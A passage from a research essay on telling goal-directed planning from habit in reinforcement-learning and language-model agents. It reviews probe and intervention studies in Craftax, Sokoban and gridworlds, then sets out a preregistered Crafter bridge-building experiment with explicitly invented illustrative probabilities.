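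The agent will probably spend more time near the target, so accidental ramps will be more common there. A simple script can correct for this by throwing the same objects from the same positions as the agent, but in random directions. The rate at which the script produces usable ramps is the rate to expect if the agent's ramps are accidents. The experimenter should also check that the agent will climb a slab that is already in place, and that it uses the walkway when it starts on the lower ledge.

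We then need the number of episodes, the number with a usable ramp, and the number in which the agent froze the slab, climbed it and reached the target. Suppose the goal explanation predicts, in writing beforehand, a usable ramp in 50 per cent of episodes, and the script produces one in 5 per cent. Someone who sees three videos of success and treats them as the whole record would calculate odds of 1,000 to 1 for the goal explanation, since each success is ten times as likely under it. If the videos came from 20 episodes and the other 17 were failures, the odds are about 55 to 1 for the script.

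In this example, the agent built ramps in 15 per cent of episodes, which doesn't fit either prediction very well. That is three times the script's rate, so the agent might be doing more than throwing at random, and a larger test would be worth running. We could not learn this from the three videos alone. XLand's speed also makes selection very easy. Each agent trained at about 50,000 steps a second, or 200,000 episodes an hour, so an accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes would supply 20 videos an hour.

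### Repeated trials in AdA

DeepMind's next agent in XLand, AdA (Adaptive Agent), learns within an episode. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the "production rules" that the designers added to the worlds. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. The designers can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects combine.

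AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, which gives it direct feedback on whether something worked. Its weights stay frozen during testing. AdA's designers report that, on hand-written tasks kept out of training, it adapted about as quickly as trained human players, and they describe its exploration as "hypothesis-driven".

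The first trial measures what the agent does before it knows the rule, and later trials measure how it uses what it has found out. The 2021 result did not separate the two. Withholding the rule is still of limited use for our question because, although the test tasks were new, AdA had practised discovering hidden rules across an enormous range of tasks, much as the CREATE agent had practised choosing among unfamiliar tools.

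An agent can also improve over trials simply by stumbling on a solution and then repeating roughly the same movements. This can work because every trial of a task starts from the same state, apart from the direction the agent faces.

Moving the target between trials would test for this. We could put an agent with AdA's kind of memory in the world with two identical ledges and wait until it uses a slab to reach the left one, even by accident. Before the next trial, we would move the target to the right ledge. An agent that repeats what worked should take the slab left again, while one that has learned what a slab can be used for should take it right. An agent that brings objects to targets out of habit would go right too, so we would still need the world with the walkway to tell these last two apart.

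In a later workshop abstract, *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions*, Klein-Seetharaman (2026) observes that tool-use benchmarks for language-model agents are typically set in environments that featured heavily in the models' pretraining, such as writing code, and introduces a benchmark with relabelled interactions instead. New labels can make a model's prior knowledge less useful, but they don't reveal how often the model had read about slabs and ledges.

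## Evidence from inside the agent, and agents built on language models

Even in a withheld-affordance test, an agent with enough habits can take the same actions as a planner, because some of its habits may happen to work in the new situation. Researchers have therefore started to look for goals and plans inside trained networks.

Researchers who study an agent's internals have two main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as where the agent will go next, from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs). If the probe succeeds, the information is in the network, though the agent may not use it. An intervention changes the activations or weights to see whether behaviour changes as expected. If it does, that is much better evidence that the agent uses the information. Neither tool avoids the objection that goals depend on the observer,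 because someone has to decide what the probe should look for.

### Redirecting reflexes in Craftax

One researcher trained a model-free agent in Craftax, a Minecraft-like survival game closely related to Crafter, and then tried to change its goal. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights. It trained with PPO for a billion steps.

The researcher first trained probes for four things the agent might be aiming at: its next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only what the agent could see. An agent standing next to a crafting table with wood in its inventory will usually make something, so predicting its next achievement doesn't require access to its goals. Adding the probes' patterns to the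 agent's activations didn't make it pursue anything else.

This is weak evidence that the agent has no internal goal, since it could store one in a form these simple probes miss. A better test would compare moments when the agent sees the same thing but then acts differently.

The researcher then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a single reward, such as for killing cows, gathering coal or placing stone on water, and transferred only the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The researcher did not measure how often the agent succeeded. When the researcher transferred the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

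The researcher concluded that the agent has partly redirectable reflexes for particular goals, but found no general planner that an experimenter could direct toward any chosen goal. However, the transferred weights came from copies of the agent that had already practised the new task for 50 million steps. Their effect shows that this practice changed few important weights, but it is much weaker evidence of how the original agent chose its actions.

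If the agent does work by reflexes, it should use a new shortcut only when something about the shortcut triggers a reflex. For example, suppose a passage that was shut throughout training opens into a chamber with coal. An agent with a coal-gathering reflex should go in if it can see the coal, but walk past if the coal is just out of view, even if it saw the coal a minute earlier. A planner that wants coal and remembers where it is should go in either way. The researcher didn't test this. A fair test would have to keep the passage shut during the extra 50 million steps too.

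### Plans in a Sokoban network

Much stronger evidence of planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model-free agent on 8-by-8 levels with four boxes. Its network has a memory laid out like the board and updates that memory in three steps, or "ticks", before each move. Earlier work had found that such agents play better when they get extra time before the first move. Planning would explain this, but so might complex learned rules of thumb.

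Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict which way a box would next leave each square, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter that square. Unlike the Craftax probes, these were far more accurate than probes given only the board. The predictions form routes between boxes and targets when drawn as arrows, and the routes grow from both ends over successive ticks.

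They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed to wait three steps (nine ticks) first to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. A habit could also fail in these levels, but there is no obvious reason it would need more time for a longer corridor.

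The interventions used levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the network's memory at the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the long route's first move at the start of that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random patterns of similar size as a control.

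| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked about 30 per cent of the time in five of the six cases, perhaps because disrupting the short route was sometimes enough. The first-layer result for boxes is therefore modest evidence, while the third-layer results are strong.

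In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design and could read its plans without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will move off that square in a certain direction.

Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the channels for box movements, the agent made the move they had chosen 86.3 per cent of the time. It did so 53.2 per cent of the time when they rewrote the channels for agent movements, partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

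Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the weights build a plan. Some weights extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop a route from growing and can spread back along it until the dead-end route is erased. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from other random starts.

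They consider this network a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal by searching internally. The evidence for the search is very good. But the goal is more rigid than the word "goal" might suggest, because the search is built around boxes and targets. If a lever elsewhere on the board removed a wall, the network probably couldn't include the lever in its plan, since its channels only represent moves.

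### A shortcut that opens too late

Because we know how this network plans, we can predict quite precisely what it should do with a new shortcut. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, but the channels don't store a route's length. The agent usually takes shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

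Suppose each route grows by one square per tick from each end. A route of 5 squares connects on the third tick and a route of 12 squares on the sixth. If both are open from the start, the short route should win. But if a wall blocks the short route until the agent's third step, the network has already had nine ticks by then, and the long route has been complete for three of them. The long route may then suppress the short one.

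Bush and colleagues tried something similar in five levels, by removing a wall after the episode started. In the two levels where the wall disappeared after one step, the network's plan switched to the shortcut. It also switched in one of the two where the wall disappeared after two steps, but not in the one where it disappeared after three. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. Five examples are too few to confirm this, and the paper gives no success rate for a larger set. When they added a wall that blocked the planned route, the plan changed in all five of their examples. As with the harmless lava in Balloch's gridworlds, an agent can easily miss an improvement when its old solution still works.

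A network that plans can therefore ignore a shortcut. Taking one is also weak evidence against skill recombination in this experiment, because the agent had pushed boxes across open floor throughout training, and a level with the wall already removed is an ordinary Sokoban level. A predictor based on similarity to the training data, using only the current board, would also predict the shorter route.

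A full test would put a door in the training levels and keep it shut until the test. Both groups trained on standard levels, which have no doors. With this network, we could check the channels before the agent moves. If the opened door still produces the negative numbers that a wall does, the agent expects the door to be solid, and we learn little about its goal from its refusal to use the door. If the network extends a route through the door but the agent still takes the old one, we would know that it had recognised the shortcut. We could then write the new route into the network's memory, as Bush and colleagues did with the long route, to check that the agent can follow it.

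### Memory in foraging agents

In Sokoban the agent can see the whole board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied model-free agents that have to remember most of their world. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a version of Craftax with a map of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 area at a time. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and food runs out if it stays in one place.

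The agents first explored in widening loops, then went back to food patches by direct routes. The researchers modelled which patch an agent would choose, using information from 50 steps before it ate. The agents preferred patches they had visited more recently and where they had eaten less and met fewer predators. A simple decoder could also use the network's memory to estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point, with better than chance accuracy up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

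Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of a capacity for planning. But an agent that walks the same kind of loop out of habit also has a predictable future position, so decoding that position doesn't show that the agent chose it in advance. The decoding also depended on an extra training objective that required the network to output its own position. Without that objective, decoding was no better than chance, so the stored positions didn't emerge from reward alone. The agents also did worse without it in large arenas, but not in small ones. Banino and colleagues changed their agent's goal code to see whether it went somewhere else, but the main experiments here didn't run that test on the stored positions.

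If these agents navigate by remembered positions, they should head straight for a known food patch and use a new gap in a barrier if they come across it on the way. Agents that remember routes should go round the barrier as before. An agent that plans routes should also make a detour to a gap it saw earlier, if the detour makes the whole trip shorter. The researchers tested their agents with frozen weights in new arenas, but the main experiments didn't include a type of passage that had always been shut in training.

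### Language models and a useless key

Agents built on language models can do much more than these small networks, but we can't verify that an affordance was withheld from them. A model that has never moved through a gridworld may still have been trained on thousands of game guides. Developers rarely publish their training text in full, and it is so large that even with a complete copy we could hardly find every passage that describes a key, a ladder or a shortcut in some form.

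Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in text versions of gridworlds. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, much like a decoy, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key present and 75.5 per cent without it. The researchers generated 100 pairs of runs, but these percentages match counts out of 49. If they used 49, the model reached the goal 35 times with the key and 37 times without it, a negligible difference. It picked up the key 33 times, which is modest evidence that it preferred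 that path.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This data-similarity explanation is plausible, but we can't derive a proper prediction from it without knowing how often keys were useful in the training text.

The researchers also used a probe to look inside the model. Before the model began its written reasoning, the probe could identify what was in each square with about 70 per cent accuracy. Its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers then checked the model's wrong moves against this decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one.

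This could mean that the model often pursued the goal using a mistaken map. But in an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any square, so a map with the goal in a random wrong place would also make many mistakes look sensible. The experiment needs such random maps as a control. Overall, the real grid explained about 87 per cent of the model's moves, compared with 82.5 per cent for the decoded map.

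The interventions were much less successful than in Sokoban. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs its move. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal much about where the model stores a goal or plan.

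### Changing a task after the agent has solved it

Researchers can also test language-model agents by changing a task that an agent has already solved. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, did this with tasks on a computer's command line. Their automated method, AGNI, works in four main steps:

1. A strong model, GPT-5.5, attempts a task several times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
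2. AGNI identifies something the attempts took for granted, such as permission to write files in a certain folder.
3. It changes the environment so that this is no longer true, but leaves the instructions and the scoring alone.
4. It checks that the original solution now fails and that GPT-5.5 can still find another.

Seven models attempted 140, 118 and 87 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each task. Average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on the first collection, from 63.6 to 37.6 on the second and from 56.2 to 39.8 on the third. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. On the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5 to 61.9 per cent, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4 to 74.2. These figures don't measure how often ordinary changes to a computer would stop an agent, because AGNI selected changes that broke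 a working solution.

When the researchers told the models what had changed, but not what to do about it, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average. This control is very useful because we can simply tell a language model what has changed, whereas if a gridworld agent ignores an open door, we have to work out indirectly whether it knew the door was open. The large recovery suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding out what had changed.

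Recognising the change did not always lead an agent to revise its approach. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. An agent that repeats a failed command may be acting out of habit, or it may be pursuing the goal but have misdiagnosed the problem.

Training on altered tasks also helps. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks, and it then solved 11.1 per cent of new altered tasks. When half of the training tasks were altered, it solved 27.6 per cent and still did about as well on ordinary tasks. Adapting to a changed environment is therefore partly a skill that a model can learn, like choosing among unfamiliar tools in CREATE.

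All of these changes were obstacles. To test a new opportunity, we could leave the old solution working and add a program that does the same job in one command instead of ten. A second new program, equally easy to find but useless for the task, would be a decoy. If the model used only the helpful program, we could conclude that it selects tools according to the task, but not that it had worked out a new way to reach its goal, because its training data probably described many similar programs.

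### Why training from scratch gives firmer evidence

An experimenter who trains an agent from scratch can search the complete training record and repeat the training with new seeds. Neither is usually possible with a ready-made language model.

The drawback is that these agents are much smaller than language models. The Craftax agent has about 5 million weights, while GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion, or 4,000 times as many. GPT-OSS-20B may work out what a shortcut is for even if the Craftax agent ignores it, so a failure in Craftax is weak evidence about language models.

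A compromise would be to train a small language model only on text the experimenter has generated, such as written records of gridworld episodes in which no door ever opens. We could then search all its training text, and still tell the model in words that the door is open. But if that text never used the word "open" about a door, the model might not be able to interpret the statement. The text would need to use the word for other things, such as boxes, so that the model had a chance to apply it to the door.

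## A worked design in Crafter with predictions fixed in advance

Hafner's survival game Crafter has enough rules that an agent trained from scratch still has plenty to learn when we withhold one. In the design below, an agent learns to play without ever putting a stone on water, and then gets a chance to reach a diamond by building a stone bridge. The design is an illustration and has not been run, and the probabilities in its predictions are invented.

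### Scores and diamonds

Many of Crafter's 22 achievements depend on others. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which is made from wood, coal and iron beside a table and a furnace. The furnace takes stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe. A player gains nothing from a second diamond in the same episode.

Researchers usually compare agents after a million training steps, using a geometric mean of their success rates:

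score = exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. These scores come from the scoreboard that Hafner (2021) published with the game's code. Most of the entries date from 2023.

| Player | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 |
| SPRING (a language model given the Crafter paper, with no training in the game) | 27.3 |
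| Achievement Distillation (told how the rewards are structured) | 21.8 |
| Curious Replay | 19.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 4.6 |

A million steps is too few for an experiment in which the diamond is the supposed goal. In Hafner's tests, DreamerV2 and PPO never learned to collect diamonds, and human experts collected one in only 12 of 100 games.

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster, and Craftax, a larger game. In Craftax-Classic, a PPO agent can train for a billion steps in 51 minutes on one graphics card and earn about 90 per cent of the maximum reward. A version with memory reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting diamonds, which it did "somewhat reliably", and eating a plant it had grown, which it did very rarely. At that speed, training 20 agents would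 take about 17 hours, whereas training one in the original Crafter would take about a week.

Matthews and colleagues also trained agents on altered maps of the larger game. One of their methods swapped random squares of the map and kept the versions the agent could learn most from. Agents trained this way collected diamonds in more than 30 per cent of episodes on the altered maps, but in only 7 per cent on ordinary ones. Layout alone can therefore greatly affect how often an agent gets a diamond, so a bridge test needs control layouts that differ as little as possible from the test layouts. Our experiment also needs to change what an agent can do with materials, whereas the swaps only moved them around.

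### Eight actions or thirty

In Hafner's code, a player can place stone on grass, sand, path, water or lava. The player can't walk on stone, so to cross water they have to place a stone and then mine it with a pickaxe, which returns the stone to the inventory and leaves a square of path. Each square of water therefore takes three actions (place, mine, step), and a single stone is enough to cross a lake of any width.

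Matthews and colleagues list the differences between Craftax-Classic and Crafter, such as limits on the number of creatures and a different method of generating terrain. None of them concerns stone, but the experimenter should still check the rule in Craftax-Classic's code before training there.

For the test, the agent stands facing east towards a channel two squares wide. One square of sand and then the diamond lie on the far side. The bridge route takes six actions for the bridge, one to step onto the sand and one to mine the diamond, for a total of 8. The channel runs south to the edge of the map but ends 13 rows to the north, so the land route takes 13 steps north, 4 east and 12 south, then one action to mine the diamond from the north, for a total of 30.

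In the standard game the agent sees only three rows north and south, so it couldn't see the land route. It might then build a bridge because it sees no alternative, or wander if it doesn't think of bridging. The code allows a larger view, and one of 31 by 31 squares, used in both training and testing, would show both routes from the start.

In this layout, if the stone doesn't go onto the water, the agent keeps it and loses only one action, reaching the diamond in 31 actions instead of 30. A planner that minimises the expected number of actions should try the bridge when 8p + 31(1 − p) < 30, where p is the probability it gives to stone replacing water. This holds when p is above 1/23, or about 4 per cent. In the maze where lava became harmless, the corresponding threshold was at least 98 per cent, so refusing to try was sensible. A refusal here is much harder to explain as caution.

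The shortcut also increases the discounted reward by a reasonable amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Matthews and colleagues used in some of their runs, a 1-point diamond is worth 0.92 if the agent takes the bridge and 0.74 if it goes by land.

### Keeping bridges out of training

DreamerV2 learned on its own to build bridges across lakes when Hafner trained it for 50 million steps, so an experimenter cannot withhold bridges just by leaving them out of the training tasks.

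The easiest way to prevent bridging is to remove water from the list of places where stone can go. The agent can still try to place stone on water, but nothing happens. If it faces water while holding stone in 1 per cent of a billion training steps, and tries to place the stone in one of every thousand of those, it will fail 10,000 times. As with the harmless lava, a planner would then avoid bridging when it became possible, just as an imitator would.

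A better approach is to stop the agent from trying at all, which an action mask can do. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses one in Crafter to steer an agent towards actions that suit its current goal. The network gives each action a score, and before the agent chooses, the mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number, so their probability is practically zero. That mask lets some forbidden actions through at random and is switched off for the last fifth of training. Either would ruin our experiment, so our mask has to apply at every training step in which the agent faces water.

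The restriction should also cover lava. An agent that had learned to cross lava by placing stone on it would need only a small generalisation to do the same with water, and a data-similarity predictor would then predict that it bridges the water.

With the mask in place, the agent learns what stone does on land but gets no evidence about what it does on water. We could achieve the same by keeping stone and lakes in separate training worlds and switching off thirst in the worlds without lakes. But the agent would then never have seen stone and lakes together, and strange behaviour in the test might only be a reaction to an unfamiliar scene.

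### Rewards that would spoil the test

Placing a stone is one of the 22 achievements. At the start of an episode, an agent holding a stone can earn a point by putting it down anywhere, including on the water in front of it. The agent would take this first step of a bridge even if it were not pursuing the diamond, so the experimenter has to remove the reward from training.

The agent then needs another reason to practise placing stones, such as building shelter, or it may stop placing them. A zombie's blow takes 2 health points from a player who is awake and 7 from one who is asleep, so being hit while asleep loses 0.7 points of reward. Training could include many nights in caves with one opening, which the agent can close with a stone, as DreamerV2 learned to do in Hafner's long training run.

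Crafter gives a point the first time the player collects stone, even if the player has just placed that stone, and another the first time the player drinks, which it can do from the channel. An agent that starts the test in a new episode could earn both points without pursuing the diamond. The test should therefore start from a saved moment in an ordinary episode, after the agent has unlocked every achievement it could earn at the channel except the diamond. By then it should have its pickaxes and a stone, and the program can fill up its food, water and energy before moving it to the channel.

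Agents guided by language models are unsuitable because the models may have read about the withheld affordance. SPRING even gives its model the Crafter paper, which mentions bridges across lakes.

We also need a comparison group trained in the same way but without the mask. If these agents still walk round the channel, even though they could learn about bridges during training, something is wrong with the layout and we will learn little from the main test.

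### The pen and the empty island

The agent's weights stay frozen throughout the test, but it has a memory. We vary two things.

The first is what the agent has seen. Before the test, the program puts it in a closed pen with one square of water in a corner, takes over its actions, and makes it place a stone on the water. It sees the water turn into stone but doesn't see anyone mine the stone or walk across. The program then gives the stone back and moves the agent to the channel with its memory intact. In the control version of the pen, the program makes it place the stone on sand. Both groups have just placed a stone, so a tendency to repeat the last action can't explain a difference between them.

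The second is where the bridge leads. In half the tests, it leads to the diamond. In the other half, the decoy condition, the same two squares of water separate the agent from an empty island, and the diamond is 30 actions away on the agent's own side.

The table gives the probability that an agent builds a bridge across both squares, according to five explanations.

| Explanation | Diamond, stone on sand in pen | Diamond, stone on water in pen | Island, stone on sand in pen | Island, stone on water in pen |
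|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nearest-neighbour imitator | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Skill recombiner | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Novelty seeker | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random action | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The planner minimises the number of actions needed to get the diamond. Without the demonstration, its prediction is only 0.5 because we don't know whether practice on land has led it to assign even a 4 per cent chance that placing a stone on water will work. When there is a demonstration, we assume that the planner usually understands it. The planner almost never bridges to the island.

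The nearest-neighbour imitator should drink or walk along the shore, as it did beside lakes in training. The 0.1 allows for the chance that its similarity measure selects a moment on land when it placed a stone.

The skill recombiner has learned to place stones and to dig through stone towards a diamond. Once a stone is on the water, the scene looks like many it has seen in the mountains, so it digs and steps forward without working out that it is building a bridge. It is more likely to start if it has seen stone on water in the pen. It has little reason to dig towards the empty island.

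A novelty-seeking agent builds a bridge because it has never built one before. It is as likely to bridge to the island as to the diamond's side, and slightly less likely to bridge to either once it has seen in the pen what stone does. An agent acting at random, with 17 actions to choose from at each step, has about a 1 in 7 billion chance of choosing the right eight in a row.

A weakness of the demonstration is that Crafter's rules never change in training, so the agent has had no practice in learning a new rule from a single example. DeepMind's AdA could do this after training on a huge range of hidden rules. Our agent might have the diamond as its goal and still not learn from what happened in the pen. If the two pens make no difference, a second version could update the weights while the agent practises in the pen, but it would no longer be a zero-shot test.

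### A bridge that only seems to lead to the diamond

The empty island is a good test for novelty seeking but a poor one for skill recombination. Seeing a diamond ahead triggers the recombiner's habits, so the recombiner, like the planner, bridges much more often to the diamond than to the island.

To separate them, we can put the diamond back across the channel and line the far bank with tables, which a player can't walk through or remove. The agent can still bridge the water towards the diamond, but a table will block it two squares from the diamond. The land route still works and still takes 30 actions.

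A planner that knows about tables should go by land, so we might give it a 0.05 probability of bridging, as with the island. A recombiner that digs and builds towards any diamond it can see should bridge about as often as before, so we give it 0.6. The experimenter first has to check that the agent understands tables, by placing a row of them between the agent and a diamond on dry land and seeing whether it goes around them.

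### Twenty seeds

Suppose we train 20 agents, one per seed, and give each 100 test worlds per condition. The worlds differ in their surroundings and in the direction of the channel. We count a training seed as bridging if its agent builds a complete bridge within 60 actions in more than half of the worlds.

Now suppose that 14 of the 20 seeds bridge to the diamond after seeing stone on water. If an explanation gave each seed a probability q of bridging, the probability it gave to this result is proportional to q¹⁴ × (1 − q)⁶. The odds in favour of the goal prediction of 0.8 over the imitator's 0.1 are

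(0.8/0.1)¹⁴ × (0.2/0.9)⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁸

This is the log-score comparison from the gridworld, written as odds. The goal prediction wins by about 500 million to 1, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the agents pursue the diamond. But the odds depend almost entirely on which rival we choose:

| Rival's predicted probability of bridging | Odds in favour of the goal prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 500 million to 1 |
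| 0.3 | About 500 to 1 |
| 0.5 | About 3 to 1 |
| 0.6 (skill recombiner) | About 0.9 to 1 |

The same 14 bridges fit the skill recombiner's prediction very slightly better than the goal prediction. The 500 million to 1 ratio was evidence only against a simple imitator. An experimenter who had written down only the imitator's prediction as the alternative would have drawn a badly mistaken conclusion, even though the calculation was correct.

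The rival prediction should therefore come from building the recombiner as a program and running it in the test layouts, not from a guess by someone who favours the goal explanation. One candidate is a behavioural clone fitted to the training record, whose input is limited to the nearest few squares and the direction of the closest diamond. Another is a library of skills learned in training, combined using successor features. People who expect habit to explain the agents' behaviour should be free to add their own programs, and the experimenter can choose the one that best predicts what the agents do in new puzzles on dry land. The experimenter then records that program's prediction for the channel before anyone tests the agents there.

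More seeds would help, but slowly. If every seed really does have a 0.8 chance of bridging, 20 seeds will typically give odds of only about 6 to 1 against the recombiner, and reaching 100 to 1 takes about 50 seeds. The bank lined with tables is much more efficient because the two predictions are further apart. If only 1 of 20 seeds bridges there, the odds in favour of the planner are

(0.05/0.6) × (0.95/0.4)¹⁹ ≈ 1.1 million

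to 1. If 12 of them bridge, the odds are billions to one in favour of the recombiner.

Counting the test worlds instead of the seeds would be a serious mistake. Twenty seeds with 100 worlds each give 2,000 episodes. If the agents bridged in 1,400 of them and we treated each episode as independent, the odds of 0.9 to 1 would become about 500,000 to 1 in favour of the recombiner, even though we had trained no more agents. An agent with frozen weights tends to do the same thing each time, so its hundredth bridge adds little evidence beyond the first few.

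Even at the level of seeds, 14 out of 20 is an imprecise result. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of agents that would bridge runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, which includes both 0.6 and 0.8. The training method may also produce some agents that plan and others that don't, so the experimenter should publish each seed's results in every condition as well as the totals.

### Preregistration

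To preregister an experiment is to deposit a dated plan that nobody can change, usually in a public archive, before collecting the results. It prevents the experimenter from choosing the goal, the rival or the method of counting after seeing what the agents did. For the bridge experiment, the plan should contain:

- the supposed goal, in words that cover the new situation, such as "collect a diamond in as few actions as possible"
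- every explanation's probability for every condition, with the code that produced it
- the number of seeds, the rule for counting a seed as bridging, and which comparison is the main one
- the checks that an agent must pass to be included.

The checks matter because some agents will be poor players. An agent that can't reach a diamond by land will probably not reach one by bridge either, and including it would make the goal prediction look worse than it should. But an experimenter who decides which agents to exclude after the test can easily find reasons to drop the ones that didn't bridge. A fair rule uses only tests without the new option. For example, it might require an agent to collect the diamond by land in 90 per cent of worlds where it has no stone to bridge the channel.

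Fitting an experiment to its prediction is usually easier in simulation than with rats, because testing an agent takes seconds and leaves no trace. An experimenter could try the channel privately, adjust the layout until the agents do what the theory predicts, and then register the prediction. To guard against this, the experimenter can debug the layout with a separate set of seeds that are excluded from the results, register the plan before training the agents for the actual experiment, and let someone else run the final test. The experimenter can also publish a cryptographic hash of each trained network before the test, so that nobody can later replace it with one that gives a more favorable result.

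### Checking the log for bridges

The mask should make bridging impossible in training, but a programming error could allow it, and one early bridge that led to a diamond might be enough to teach an agent to build bridges. Hafner's code includes a recorder that can save the agent's action, its position and a map of the whole world at every step. A bridge built in training would appear in these maps as a water square that turned to stone.

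The map shows creatures and arrows on top of the ground beneath them, and arrows can fly over water. A program that flags every water square whose label changes will therefore produce false positives when a skeleton shoots across a lake. To avoid this, the program should compare each square with the last ground material recorded there.

Saving everything is also impractical for long runs, because a billion maps at 4,096 bytes each would fill about 4 terabytes per seed before compression. It is simpler to add a counter to the game's stone-placing code that goes up whenever a stone lands on water or lava. A second counter can record how often the agent chose to place a stone while facing either. Both counters should be zero at the end of training, and the plan should exclude any seed where either is not. Complete logs of a random sample of episodes would let other researchers check that the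 counters work.

Even with a zero count, the agent may have seen something in training that looks much like a finished bridge, such as a narrow strip of land between two lakes in the random terrain. That isn't a leak, because the agent didn't make it, but the similarity predictor should have access to those episodes too.

### What each result would mean

| Where the agents build bridges | Most likely explanation |
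|---|---|
| To the diamond, but not to the island or the bank lined with tables | They choose the bridge because it gets them to the diamond |
| To the diamond and the bank lined with tables, but not to the island | They build towards diamonds they can see |
| In all three layouts | They are drawn to something new, or put stones on water whenever they can |
| To the diamond only after seeing stone on water | They needed to learn that it was possible |
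| Nowhere, although the comparison group bridges to the diamond | Unclear without further tests |

The first result would be strong evidence for the goal prediction, though only for agents trained in this way and for a goal they had pursued thousands of times. If this result occurred and the pen had no effect, the agents must have inferred what stone would do on water from what it does on land. That would be more impressive, but it would also be a good reason to check the logs again for a leak.

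If the last result occurs, the experimenter can do part of the work for the agents to find out which step they are missing. In one version, the program places the first stone and leaves the agent to mine it, cross and bridge the second square. In another, the program builds the whole bridge. An agent that takes the long way round despite a finished bridge hasn't shown that it can use any shortcut, so its failure to build one is little evidence about its goal. An agent that crosses a finished bridge but never starts one either doesn't expect stone to replace water or doesn't look for ways to shorten its route.

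With a model-based agent such as DreamerV3, we could distinguish those two explanations directly by giving its learned model the view across the channel and the action of placing a stone. If the model predicts that there will still be water in front of the agent, then not knowing that stone can be placed on water is enough to explain why the agent walks. If it predicts stone there, and also predicts that mining the stone leaves a path, the agent knows enough to plan the bridge. Walking 30 actions to the diamond would then be much stronger evidence against the goal prediction.
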